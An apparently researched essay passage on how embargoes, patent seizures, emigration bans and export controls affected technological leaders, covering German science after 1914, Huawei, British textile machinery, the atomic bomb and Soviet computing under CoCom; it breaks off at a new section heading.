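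The damage was greatest in fields that had relied on foreign work. Of American biochemists' citations to frontier research, 32 percent had been to work from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with only 6 percent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than if they had fared like the biologists. The damage was about twice as great for scientists who lost access to the top 1 percent of papers as for those who lost access to the top 3 percent, and the most productive scientists lost by far the most output in absolute terms. Scientists in the affected fields had not regained their relative position by 1930, although German journals reached Harvard almost as quickly in 1927 as before the war.

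These findings are discouraging for a coalition of followers, because followers who stop talking to the leader lose access to the work they most need. Citations to enemy research fell somewhat more among Allied scientists than among those of Germany and its partners. That does not prove that the Allies lost more overall, since the study compares productivity between fields that depended more or less on foreign work and does not estimate a total loss for either side. The estimates also cover the war and the boycott together. Iaria and colleagues control for war deaths, fighting on a country's territory and changes that affected a whole field within one camp, so wartime disruption is unlikely to explain the difference between fields. But they cannot show how much less damage a peacetime boycott would have done.

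Germany's lead in physics seems to have survived the boycott. Werner Heisenberg published his first version of quantum mechanics from Göttingen in 1925, when organisers still excluded Germans from about half of international conferences. The German government did much more harm to German science in 1933, when it dismissed Jewish academics. Many of them moved to the United States, where they contributed substantially to American invention.

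### The seizure of German patents

The Allies also took what chemical technology they could from Germany, the leader in the field. The American Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let firms use German patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice, Congress extended the act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed them cheaply to American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. This was the reverse of an embargo because it spread the leader's technology to followers instead of cutting off trade with the leader.

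In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) measured the effect on American invention. They divided nearly 129,000 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow categories, 336 of which contained at least one licensed German patent. They then compared the number of patents by American inventors in those 336 categories and in the rest. New tariffs and better scientific education helped the whole industry, so they should not explain a difference between categories.

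Licensing raised American invention by about 20 percent, but the full effect took eight or nine years. Through the 1930s American inventors received nearly 60 percent more patents a year in the licensed categories than they otherwise would have. American firms chose which patents to license, and may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using all the confiscated patents that firms could have licensed, and found similar results. They also checked French inventors, who could not use the licences, and found no effect.

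The long delay fits the idea that much of the knowledge was tacit. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. BASF had left critical information out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce. The chemical company Du Pont gained about four times as much from a patent it had licensed itself as from one licensed by another firm, probably because it learned by making the product.

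German inventors kept inventing in these fields. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, studied nearly 80,000 chemical patents issued in Germany. After 1918, German inventors applied for 28 percent more patents in fields where American firms had licensed their earlier patents, compared with other chemical fields. Some of the new patents were minor, perhaps filed to block competitors, but the increase was still 17 percent among patents that their owners paid to renew for at least five years. Baten and colleagues suggest that the threat of competition drove the increase, since the effect was strongest where German firms had previously faced little competition. Part of the increase may have other causes, because patenting in the licensed fields may already have been growing slightly faster before 1918.

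Both sides therefore invented more in the fields where the United States licensed German patents. Subtracting 28 percent from 20 percent does not give the change in the lead, because the figures come from different patent systems and the Americans started from a very low base. German firms were patenting again in the United States in the 1920s, but they never recovered their near-monopoly in dyes. The followers benefited mainly from several years without German competition, tariffs that prolonged this shelter, and the patents. The boycott of German scientists probably hindered them, because it kept American chemists away from the people who could have explained what the patents left out.

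### Huawei since 2019

Huawei led in equipment for fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. In May 2019 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, claimed that competitors would need two or three years to catch up, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Huawei also briefly shipped more phones than any other company, in the second quarter of 2020.

The United States added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American components and to Google's Android apps and services. Huawei could still order advanced chips of its own design from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In 2020 the US government closed this gap by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC used American machines and software, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September.

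American officials also pressed allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Australia had already done so in 2018. Britain decided in January 2020 to allow Huawei a limited role, but reversed this in July and told operators to remove its 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Britain's reason was that the ban on supplying Huawei would force the company to replace its American-made chips with others whose security was harder to assess. The ban thus helped persuade an ally to stop buying from Huawei. Other countries were slower, and operators in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America continued to buy its equipment.

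The controls did not cut Huawei off from chips completely. It had stockpiled them before the deadline, and American officials later licensed some firms to sell it older types. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by the Chinese firm SMIC. The chip reached mass production about three years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which matches the time to substitutes in the worked example, but it was still behind TSMC's best. Huawei now also sells AI chips.

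According to The Standard's *Huawei posts 22 percent growth in annual revenue* (2026), Huawei's phone business collapsed because it lost access to advanced chips and Android, and this caused total revenue to fall in 2021. In late 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could escape the restrictions. Some of the lost sales therefore moved to a new Chinese competitor.

| Period | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) | Change on the year before |
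|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 891 | not given |
| 2021 | about 630 | −29% |
| 2023 | about 704 | not given |
| 2024 | 862 | +22.4% |
| 2025 | 880.9 | +2.2% |
| First half of 2026 | 467.8 | +9.6% |

The Standard's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36pc on rising costs, R&D spending* (2026) implies that Huawei's revenue was about 922 billion yuan in the twelve months to June 2026. That is more than in 2020, but the recovery took over five years and came partly from new products. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*, revenue from its car technology rose from about 26 billion yuan in 2024 to 45 billion in 2025. The whole company's revenue grew by about the same amount that year.

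Huawei's phones have recovered in China but much less elsewhere. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Smartphone Shipments Decline YoY in Q3* (2026) puts Huawei's share of the Chinese market at 21.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of Apple at 17.8 percent, with Honor holding another 13 percent. Huawei's shipments had risen by 17.3 percent in a year while the market shrank by 15.4 percent, which implies a share of about 15 percent a year earlier. If its competitors' sales had stayed level, Huawei's share would have risen to only about 17 percent. Worldwide, Huawei was still not among the five largest phone makers in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in Dinheiro Vivo's *Lucros da Huawei baixam 35,9% até junho para 3,1 mil milhões* (2026).

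Replacing foreign technology has also been expensive. Huawei spent 121 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, or 25.9 percent of its revenue, up from 21.8 percent in 2025. Its net profit fell by 36 percent to 23.8 billion yuan. Research spending rose by more than profit fell, although higher memory chip prices also reduced profit. Some of the research money goes to products Huawei would have developed anyway, but some pays for substitutes for things it used to buy, and that part is like the money spent on the bulletproof vest in Schelling's example.

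Huawei's network equipment business suffered much less. Base stations need fewer advanced chips than phones, and it matters less if those chips are somewhat larger or use more power. Huawei also kept its sales in China, which has the world's largest 5G network. It remains the largest maker of telecoms equipment, and its infrastructure business brought in 42.6 percent of its revenue in 2025, slightly more than phones and other consumer devices. It is harder to tell whether the technical lead that Ren claimed has shrunk. Market share is a poor measure of that lead, because an operator may buy from Ericsson or Nokia when the law forbids Huawei, even if Huawei's equipment is better.

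### Whose lead shrank, and why

The embargo had its clearest effect on Huawei's phones. Huawei lost its market position within about a year of losing its chips, and no general slump or change in taste could explain such a sudden fall. Germany lost ground more slowly and for several reasons. Followers took a lasting share of the chemical industry, but mostly by building their own plants while the war and tariffs protected them from competition, with help from patents they had seized. Britain's exports suffered in some years, with no visible effect on its industrial lead.

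Markets were easier to replace than inputs. British merchants sold to Latin America, and smugglers sold their goods in Europe. Napoleon controlled no input that Britain's cotton industry needed, since its raw cotton came from overseas and its machines were made at home. Huawei relied on Chinese customers, but it had no comparable replacement for TSMC's chips until SMIC could make some of them.

Huawei is a doubtful precedent for followers who want to embargo a leader. Huawei led in 5G equipment, but the coalition could do so much damage because the United States and its partners led in the chips, chipmaking machines and software that Huawei needed. Neither Napoleon's allies nor the opponents of German science controlled a comparable chokepoint.

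## Could bans on exporting machines and on emigration keep know-how at home?

If only one country has a technology, it can withhold it without allies. Britain tried this for more than a century by forbidding skilled workers to take their trades abroad and manufacturers to export machines. The United States tried it with the atomic bomb after the Second World War. But both countries had to stop the people who had the knowledge from passing it on, and a few of those people were enough to help a rival.

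### The British bans

In 1695 Parliament banned exports of the stocking frame, a knitting machine, and in 1718 it passed its first law against recruiting artisans. *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon 2023) connects the 1718 law with the Scottish financier John Law, who had brought 200 to 300 British workers and relatives to France. The law named wool workers, metalworkers and makers of clocks and watches. A law of 1749 added cotton and silk workers and banned exports of tools for making wool and silk cloth. Between 1774 and 1786 Parliament extended the export ban to machines for cotton, iron and steel, and even to their models and plans.

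The government printed the main penalties in its official newspaper, The Gazette, for anyone who might not know them.

| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Recruiting an artisan to work abroad (1718 law) | Up to £100 and three months in prison |
| Recruiting an artisan to work abroad (1749 law) | £500 per artisan and a year in prison, then £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence |
| Staying abroad as an artisan for six months after an official warning to return | Loss of British property, inheritance rights and nationality |
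| Exporting forbidden tools | £200 and loss of the tools |
| Knowingly carrying them as a ship's captain, or letting them through as a customs officer | £100, and the officer also lost his job |

Customs officers could seize forbidden machines on any ship bound for a foreign port, and they kept half the auction proceeds. Anyone who successfully sued an offender received half the fine. Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) reproduces a warning that the government issued six days after Napoleon's abdication, as the Continent reopened to British travellers.

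Even so, the bans worked badly. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the government's efforts, to show that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite great ingenuity by officials. Exporters took machines apart, described them falsely or shipped them from minor ports. Fishermen from Rye carried hidden parts across the Channel. Smugglers could insure a cargo against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article.

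Artisans were harder to stop than machines. About 3,000 people a year left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812, and port officials could not easily tell a skilled spinner from a labourer. Samuel Mearbeck escaped with his cutlery tools and later wrote to his mother that Boston customs officers had laughed at his joke about the false oath he had sworn.

Recruiters had more to fear than artisans. In 1798–99 a British court tried the businessman Lieven Bauwens and his associates, who had told workers they were going to Hamburg, although Bauwens wanted them in France. The threats against artisans backfired. In 1824 a parliamentary committee found that many artisans abroad were afraid to come home because they wrongly believed they would be punished. In its report, printed in the parliamentary record Hansard, the committee called it "extremely difficult, if not impossible"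 to stop a determined artisan from leaving. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that June.

Britain kept the ban on exporting machines because textile manufacturers did not want foreign competitors to have them, but machine makers wanted to sell abroad. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage complained that the ban sacrificed the people who made machines to those who used them.

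From 1825 the Board of Trade licensed some machine exports, much as governments do under modern export controls. By 1843 it had received 2,098 applications and refused only 10 percent. It was fairly lenient about exports to Egypt and India, which it did not regard as competitors, and stricter about Europe and the United States. But British firms could export machine tools more or less freely, so a foreigner could buy the tools to build a forbidden machine and hire a British worker to use them. Supporters of free trade argued that the ban now mostly hurt British inventors and machine makers, and Parliament repealed it in August 1843.

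### Slater and the Cockerills

Samuel Slater learned his trade as an apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill. Its owner had been a partner of Richard Arkwright, who patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine. In October 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to the mechanic John Hague for his work on textile machinery. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) reports that Slater decided to leave England after reading about this reward in a newspaper.

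Samuel Slater sailed to New York in 1789 and went on to Rhode Island, where the merchant Moses Brown had bought copies of English spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater had brought no models or drawings that a customs officer could have found, and he rebuilt the machines from memory. By the end of 1790, Brown's mill was spinning cotton by water power.

In the same year, William Pollard of Philadelphia applied for a patent on his own version of the water frame. It included two recent English improvements, but apparently had only two pairs of rollers where Arkwright's had four. This seriously limited how far the machine could draw out the cotton.

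William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, tried Sweden and Russia before settling in 1798 in Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium but was then under French rule. In 1807 he opened a workshop in nearby Liège to build machines for carding and spinning wool, and in 1810 he became a French citizen. Napoleon's embargo kept most British competitors out of Cockerill's market. In 1811 his son Charles James toured France to set up machinery for customers.

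Another son, John, helped build the business into a much larger one, with its own mines and coke ovens and, by the late 1830s, more than 2,000 workers. Britain still restricted machine exports to Europe then, so a policy meant to keep know-how in Britain was protecting the Cockerills' firm from British competitors.

### How long the machines took

The spinning jenny reached America within about five years of its British patent, but other machines took much longer.

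| Machine | Date in Britain | Arrival abroad | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Patented 1770 | Philadelphia, 1774–75 | About 5 years |
| Spinning jenny | Patented 1770 | France, by 1786 at the latest | At most 16 years, probably far less |
| Water frame | Patented 1769 | France, by 1786 at the latest | At most 17 years |
| Water frame | Patented 1769 | United States, 1790 | 21 years |
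| Spinning mule | Invented 1779 | Philadelphia, 1783, but nobody could assemble it | 4 years, plus the time to get one working |
| Power loom that stops when the shuttle jams | Patented 1796 | Philadelphia, by 1814 | Up to 18 years |

The French dates come from the career of John Holker, a Lancashire man who fought in a failed rebellion, fled to France and became an adviser to its government. He introduced both the jenny and the water frame there before he died in 1786.

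The spinning jenny was a simple machine that a worker turned by hand. Joseph Hague left Liverpool in May 1774, the year Parliament banned exports of cotton machinery, and had built a jenny in Philadelphia by the following March. A month later, a Philadelphia magazine printed a picture and description of another. The water frame was harder to copy because it needed accurate metal rollers and a mill to drive it.

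The bans caused at most these delays, and probably less. France had the jenny early, but in 1790 it still had only a twentieth as many as Britain, so secrecy cannot have been the main obstacle. Lower French wages made it less worthwhile to replace workers with machines. British manufacturers were also slow to take up the power loom, so an American who got one in 1814 was less far behind than the patent dates suggest. Jeremy attributes the timing in Philadelphia to a mixture of market forces, technical difficulties and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer, and nobody has isolated the effect of the law.

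A region could also have a machine without using it widely. In 1820, jennies still held nearly half of the spindles around Philadelphia whose type Jeremy could identify, partly because water frames could not spin woollen yarn.

### What a machine leaves out

A machine comes without the tacit knowledge of the people who built and ran it. Joseph Hague, for example, had already built a jenny but could not put together the spinning mule that reached Philadelphia in 1783. Jeremy concludes that a new technology needed an informed mechanic when it first arrived in a country. Once local people were using it, they could learn about later improvements from books, drawings or examples.

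British engineers and manufacturers disagreed about how well the French could copy British machines by 1824. Henry Maudslay, a leading London machine builder, told Parliament that the French could copy the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow thought the French would need a full-size machine, because even a model would be inadequate. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but failed to get them working. Jeremy thinks Maudslay was judging by his own workshop, which had precision tools that foreign competitors did not yet have.

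Iron making depended even more on skill. To turn brittle cast iron into wrought iron, a worker called a puddler stirred the molten metal in a coal-fired furnace and judged from its look and feel when it was ready. In 1817 the French engineer Georges Dufaud visited the Cyfarthfa works in Wales, then the largest ironworks in Britain, and saw every stage of production. Bensimon estimates that British iron technology was about 35 years ahead of the French at the time. One of the Welsh owners later told Dufaud, "You stole it from us," when visiting a works that Dufaud managed in France.

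But seeing the process was not enough, so from 1820 Dufaud brought in about fifty British workers, although recruiting them was still a crime in Britain. He planned to pair each puddler with an intelligent French assistant. He later told a French government inquiry that his French workers were cheaper to hire but cost him more overall, because they burned more fuel and wasted more iron. He had hired them in their early twenties and expected only their children, who would grow up with the work, to match the British. Dufaud had a reason to exaggerate, because the inquiry was deciding whether to keep high duties on British iron. Still, his account is more believable because he had paid a lot for the foreign workers and complained about the expense.

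Cotton mill owners also had to learn how to organise the work. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied this using French surveys of individual plants from around 1800 and the 1840s. Several French firms already sold spinning machines around 1800, so access to machines was no longer the main problem. But spinners had previously worked at home, and few people in France knew how to lay out a mill or manage its workers.

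The first mills varied greatly in productivity. Juhász and colleagues found that owners chose the number of floors and the shape of the building almost at random, as one would expect if they were experimenting. Later mills had a much narrower range of designs. Between 1806 and 1840, plant productivity in cotton spinning rose by 82 percent, or about 1.8 percent a year, mainly because the worst mills closed and better ones replaced them.

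Metalworking and paper making also became more productive, by 68 and 33 percent. But firms in those industries had worked in plants for centuries, and productivity rose at weak and strong plants alike rather than because the worst ones disappeared. In cotton, early mills did better if they were close to other productive mills, and newer mills did better than older ones, even after allowing for their newer machines. If the main problem had been learning to run the machines, the older mills should have had the advantage. The French therefore needed decades to get the full benefit of machines they already had. British owners often kept strangers out of their mills, which made it harder to copy their solutions, but Juhász and colleagues do not measure how much this delayed the French.

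People can also draw others into a field, as Jewish academic chemists dismissed in Germany did in the United States after 1933. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared American patenting in these émigrés' research fields with that in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's 2014 summary of the research, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States*.

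To check whether the émigrés had moved into fields that were already growing in America, Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. They again found a substantial increase, part of which came from American researchers who were new to these fields. The rise of 31 percent is larger than the 20 percent that followed the licensing of confiscated German patents after the First World War, but the periods and fields differ too much to compare closely. In a brief version of *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* for the Cato Institute, Moser and colleagues explain that they could not do the same for physicists, whose work was often secret and rarely patented.

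### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. About two dozen members of a British mission had worked on it at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. But in August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. The act made it a crime to share secret information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain, and the worst offences carried the death penalty.

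The McMahon Act came too late to keep the design from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, had also passed on secrets. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, was reading about 3,000 pages of new material in September 1944. After the war, a physicist working for Soviet intelligence found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in its safes.

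On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, four years and six weeks after the first American test. That July, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Britain did not test a bomb until 3 October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans, even though far more of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

This does not mean that stolen documents are worth more than experienced people, because Britain started later and had much less to spend. Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, while the British government decided to build one only in January 1947. The Americans had also kept British scientists away from their plutonium plants, so Britain had to work out much of the production process for itself. The returning scientists did help with the design. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the project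 and could ask his former colleagues what they remembered. Fuchs was one of them until his arrest in 1950, so he helped both the Soviet and British projects.

The Americans had needed a little under three years to build a bomb after creating the Manhattan Project in August 1942. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's decision to build one, and Britain took nearly six from its own decision, although both knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to build it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) offer part of the explanation in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on designers' recollections, they argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, so if one generation of designers failed to train another, a later attempt would be closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

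Even the physicists who started the project underestimated the practical work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. As MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent, the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks.

An American experiment in the 1960s gives some reason to doubt that a first design requires much tacit knowledge. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. But they never had to make the plutonium, shape it or build the bomb, and those steps require much of the engineering skill.

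Spying probably saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet scientists were developing their own design, which they tested in September 1951, so copying the American bomb brought their first test forward by about two years at most. The stolen documents could not provide plutonium, and the first Soviet production reactor started only in June 1948, 14 months before the first test.

It is harder to say how long the McMahon Act delayed Britain, because nobody knows how much the Americans would otherwise have shared. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

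### People or machines

The British bans probably delayed the spread of most textile machines by a few years at most. The water frame's 21-year delay in reaching America is an upper limit, and part of it had nothing to do with the law. Britain's lead did not collapse after the bans ended. Bensimon cites figures in which Britain's share of the combined manufacturing output of Britain, France, Germany and the United States fell from 45 percent in 1825–34 to 35 percent in 1875–84. Perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from four years to five or six.

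While a technology was new, stopping people mattered more than stopping machines. Slater needed no machine from England, but the mule in Philadelphia was useless without someone who understood it. Stopping people was also much harder, because officials could not see what a traveller knew. The same would be true of an AI researcher today. The historian J. R. Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800, or roughly eleven a year, and they were enough to bring over the main spinning machines.

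Once foreign workshops had trained workers and good tools, they could copy a new machine from an example, so machines became more important. For the nuclear bomb, material and plants were a bottleneck from the start. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and capable institutions among the things a country needs, as well as trained specialists. A leading country can guard a plant more easily than a person's memory, but a rival with enough money can build its own plant.

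Governments can also give people a reason to stay. Bensimon describes how some Birmingham arms makers, out of work in 1812, hoped to leave for America with their tools. The Board of Trade suggested that the government find them work rather than threaten them with the law.

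## Did the Western embargo hold back Soviet technology?

The Western embargo probably slowed Soviet progress in computers and microelectronics, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The Soviet economy also made poor use of the Western technology it obtained, and this alone could explain much of its lag. Unlike Britain's machine bans and the McMahon Act, which single governments imposed, the embargo on the Soviet bloc needed many governments to cooperate through CoCom.

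### How CoCom worked

CoCom started work in Paris in January 1950, four months after the first Soviet atomic test. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, joined by 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17. CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone, so each government applied the joint decisions through its own export licences. Switzerland and Sweden, which made some of the goods under embargo, stayed out but cooperated informally.

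*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes three CoCom lists. The lists for weapons and for nuclear materials caused little argument. The third covered dual-use industrial goods, such as computers and jet engines. CoCom banned some of these outright, limited the quantity of others, and let members sell the rest if they kept track of how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It shrank to 118 by July 1958 and had 149 items in 1976. These counts are only a rough guide to strictness, because an item could be one product or a class of products.

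A firm that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to seek an exception, which every CoCom member had to approve. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and most of the 1977 total was for computers. CoCom considered 1,087 requests that year and rejected only 31. The embargo could still have blocked many other sales, because firms had little reason to apply for those they expected CoCom to refuse. CoCom also took older technology off its lists. According to a note in SAILDART (1988), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, it lifted its restrictions on a given computer technology after five years on average.

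### From products to know-how

J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the Pentagon task force behind the Bucy Report (Defense Science Board, 1976). The report called control of know-how "absolutely vital" to American technological superiority. A country that learns how to make computers, rather than just buying one, can make thousands and may learn to improve them.

On this view, the most dangerous exports are complete factories, detailed instruction in how to run them, and "keystone" equipment, meaning machines that help a factory make many other products. Precision grinders for ball bearings are the usual example. The Nixon administration allowed an American firm to sell some to the Soviet Union, where they probably helped make missile guidance more accurate.

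The Pentagon's list of critical technologies covered 15 broad areas, and American officials pressed CoCom to adopt similar controls. Civilian and military factories often use the same know-how, so controls on know-how tend to cover more of the economy than controls on products. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Bucy Report even recommended controlling some computers meant for ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that familiarity with computers would better prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.

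### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA's secret assessment *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives the most detailed estimates of the lag. It compares when American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered civilian products that did the same job.

| Technology | American lead in late 1984 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips (random-access) | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Magnetic core memory (an older type) | about 5 years |
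| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

Even a lag of a few years was a large gap. The capacity of the best memory chips quadrupled roughly every three years, so a country three to five years behind had chips with a tenth to a quarter of that capacity.

Comparing dates of first delivery also understates the lag of a country that makes only a few units. Firms outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The agency thought that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several more years to the American lead. Low volume also slowed learning, because engineers who make millions of chips soon find out which production steps ruin them.

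A 1983 US intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's, but up to 15 years behind in some important areas of computing. In 1987 an expert panel estimated in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that the Soviets lagged by 5 to 10 years in most dual-use technology, and it saw no sign that the gap was shrinking.

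### The Farewell papers

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began passing on documents about how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published much of their content in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

The documents described a system in which weapons designers asked for particular documents or machines. The Military Industrial Commission approved the requests, set a budget for each and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this, or roughly $1.4 billion. Between 1976 and 1980 the agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests. About 90 percent of the documents they collected were unclassified, and some came from public databases and scientific conferences.

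The trade ministry and the intelligence services also bought production equipment in bulk through dummy companies and false licences. Over about ten years they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, some of it legally. According to the Pentagon, this equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

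Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years in developing a new radar. Such estimates may be too high, because managers had a reason to exaggerate the programme's benefits. Saving time on one component also might not bring a weapon into service sooner. The Pentagon thought that the Soviet Union still took about as long to field advanced weapons, although the weapons were better.

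### Why the official estimates disagree

The CIA and the Pentagon both put the Soviet lag in the mid-1980s at four to six years, the CIA for microprocessors and the Pentagon for microelectronics. The CIA expected the lag to grow during the 1980s, whereas the Pentagon believed it had roughly halved in a decade.

To reduce its lag from 11 years to 5 in ten years, as the Pentagon's figures imply, Soviet industry would have had to cover about 16 years of Western progress in that time. The starting figure is also doubtful. By the CIA's dates, the Soviet equivalent of a 1974 Intel chip appeared only three years after the original, which is hard to reconcile with a general lag of 10–12 years. Mountain's 1978 estimate that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics also suggests a shorter lag.

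The Pentagon may have been thinking of mass production, where the Soviet Union started from a much lower base and smuggled equipment would have helped most. It did not explain how it measured the lead, so this is only a guess.

The officials' interests may have mattered too, and not only in Mountain's case. By 1985 the Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls, and its case was stronger if a large lead was disappearing through theft and smuggling. The National Academies panel was worried about what controls cost American firms, and it could argue more easily for narrower controls if the Soviet lag had persisted despite a huge acquisition programme. The CIA's assessment was secret, so it was not meant to persuade the public, but it relied on fragmentary information.

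The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* (1987) reported a Pentagon estimate that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology the West denied it. By the same estimate, the United States would then have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up. The National Academies panel examined a Pentagon study that made estimates of this kind and found its method and conclusions unconvincing.

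### Copying IBM

In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs because they shared an architecture, the set of instructions that a program can give the machine. Another manufacturer could build a machine with different circuits and still run IBM's software, as long as the machine executed the same instructions. IBM described the architecture in manuals that anyone could read.

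The Soviet Union could design capable computers, such as the BESM-6 of the late 1960s, but it had many incompatible models and little software for them. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to adopt IBM's architecture, and in 1969 they agreed to develop the Ryad series of computers with their East European allies. The embargo may have influenced this choice. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that changes in Western export controls led to corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy.

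Production of the first Ryad computers began in 1972, about eight years after IBM announced the System/360. IBM had already announced the System/370 in 1970. Soviet designers used it as their next model, and the Farewell papers describe a request for the KGB to obtain technical documents on several System/370 machines and their operating system. The second Ryad series began to appear around 1977, the year IBM announced a faster successor to its largest System/370 machines. The Soviet bloc was therefore still about seven years behind after producing two generations of computers.

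Ryad gave Soviet users access to a large body of IBM software, which would have taken many years to write. But copying an architecture did not give Soviet factories the know-how to make reliable parts. The KGB obtained Western disk systems to help build disk drives for military versions of Ryad, yet Soviet disks were still about a decade behind in the mid-1980s. A fast disk needs very precise mechanical parts and magnetic surfaces, which are much harder to copy than an instruction set.

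The CIA found that Soviet versions of American microprocessors appeared three to seven years after the originals. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A took five years, and by then Intel was already selling the more powerful 8086. The Soviet version of the 8086 appeared six years after the American release.

A country that needs five years to copy each American chip stays five years behind unless it copies faster or designs something new. The Pentagon expected copying to take longer, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections in each new chip and master more complicated production steps.

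### The case for the embargo

In 1981 Philip Hanson, a leading scholar of Soviet technology imports, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed Soviet progress. Asia Times goes further, attributing the failure of the Soviet chip industry to American leadership and CoCom.

The size of the Soviet effort to get around the embargo is evidence that the embargo hurt. A government that could buy what it wanted would not have needed such a large network of spies and dummy companies. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Soviet agencies met only about a third of designers' requests each year, and took this as a sign that Western security measures and export controls had some effect. Yet spies would have been useful even without CoCom, since Western firms would not have sold all their secrets, nor governments their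 newest weapons.

The lag was also long in supercomputers, which were among the easiest things to withhold. The National Academies panel thought a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive items that exist in small numbers, such as supercomputers. But supercomputers are also hard to build, so one would expect a long lag with or without an embargo.

The prices that smugglers charged suggest a weaker effect. According to the Pentagon, Soviet buyers paid smugglers well, but not outrageously. If the embargo had made Western machines almost impossible to get, prices should have been much higher. However, prices do not reflect the embargo's full effect, because a smuggled machine may come without spare parts, training or repairs.

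### The case for the economy

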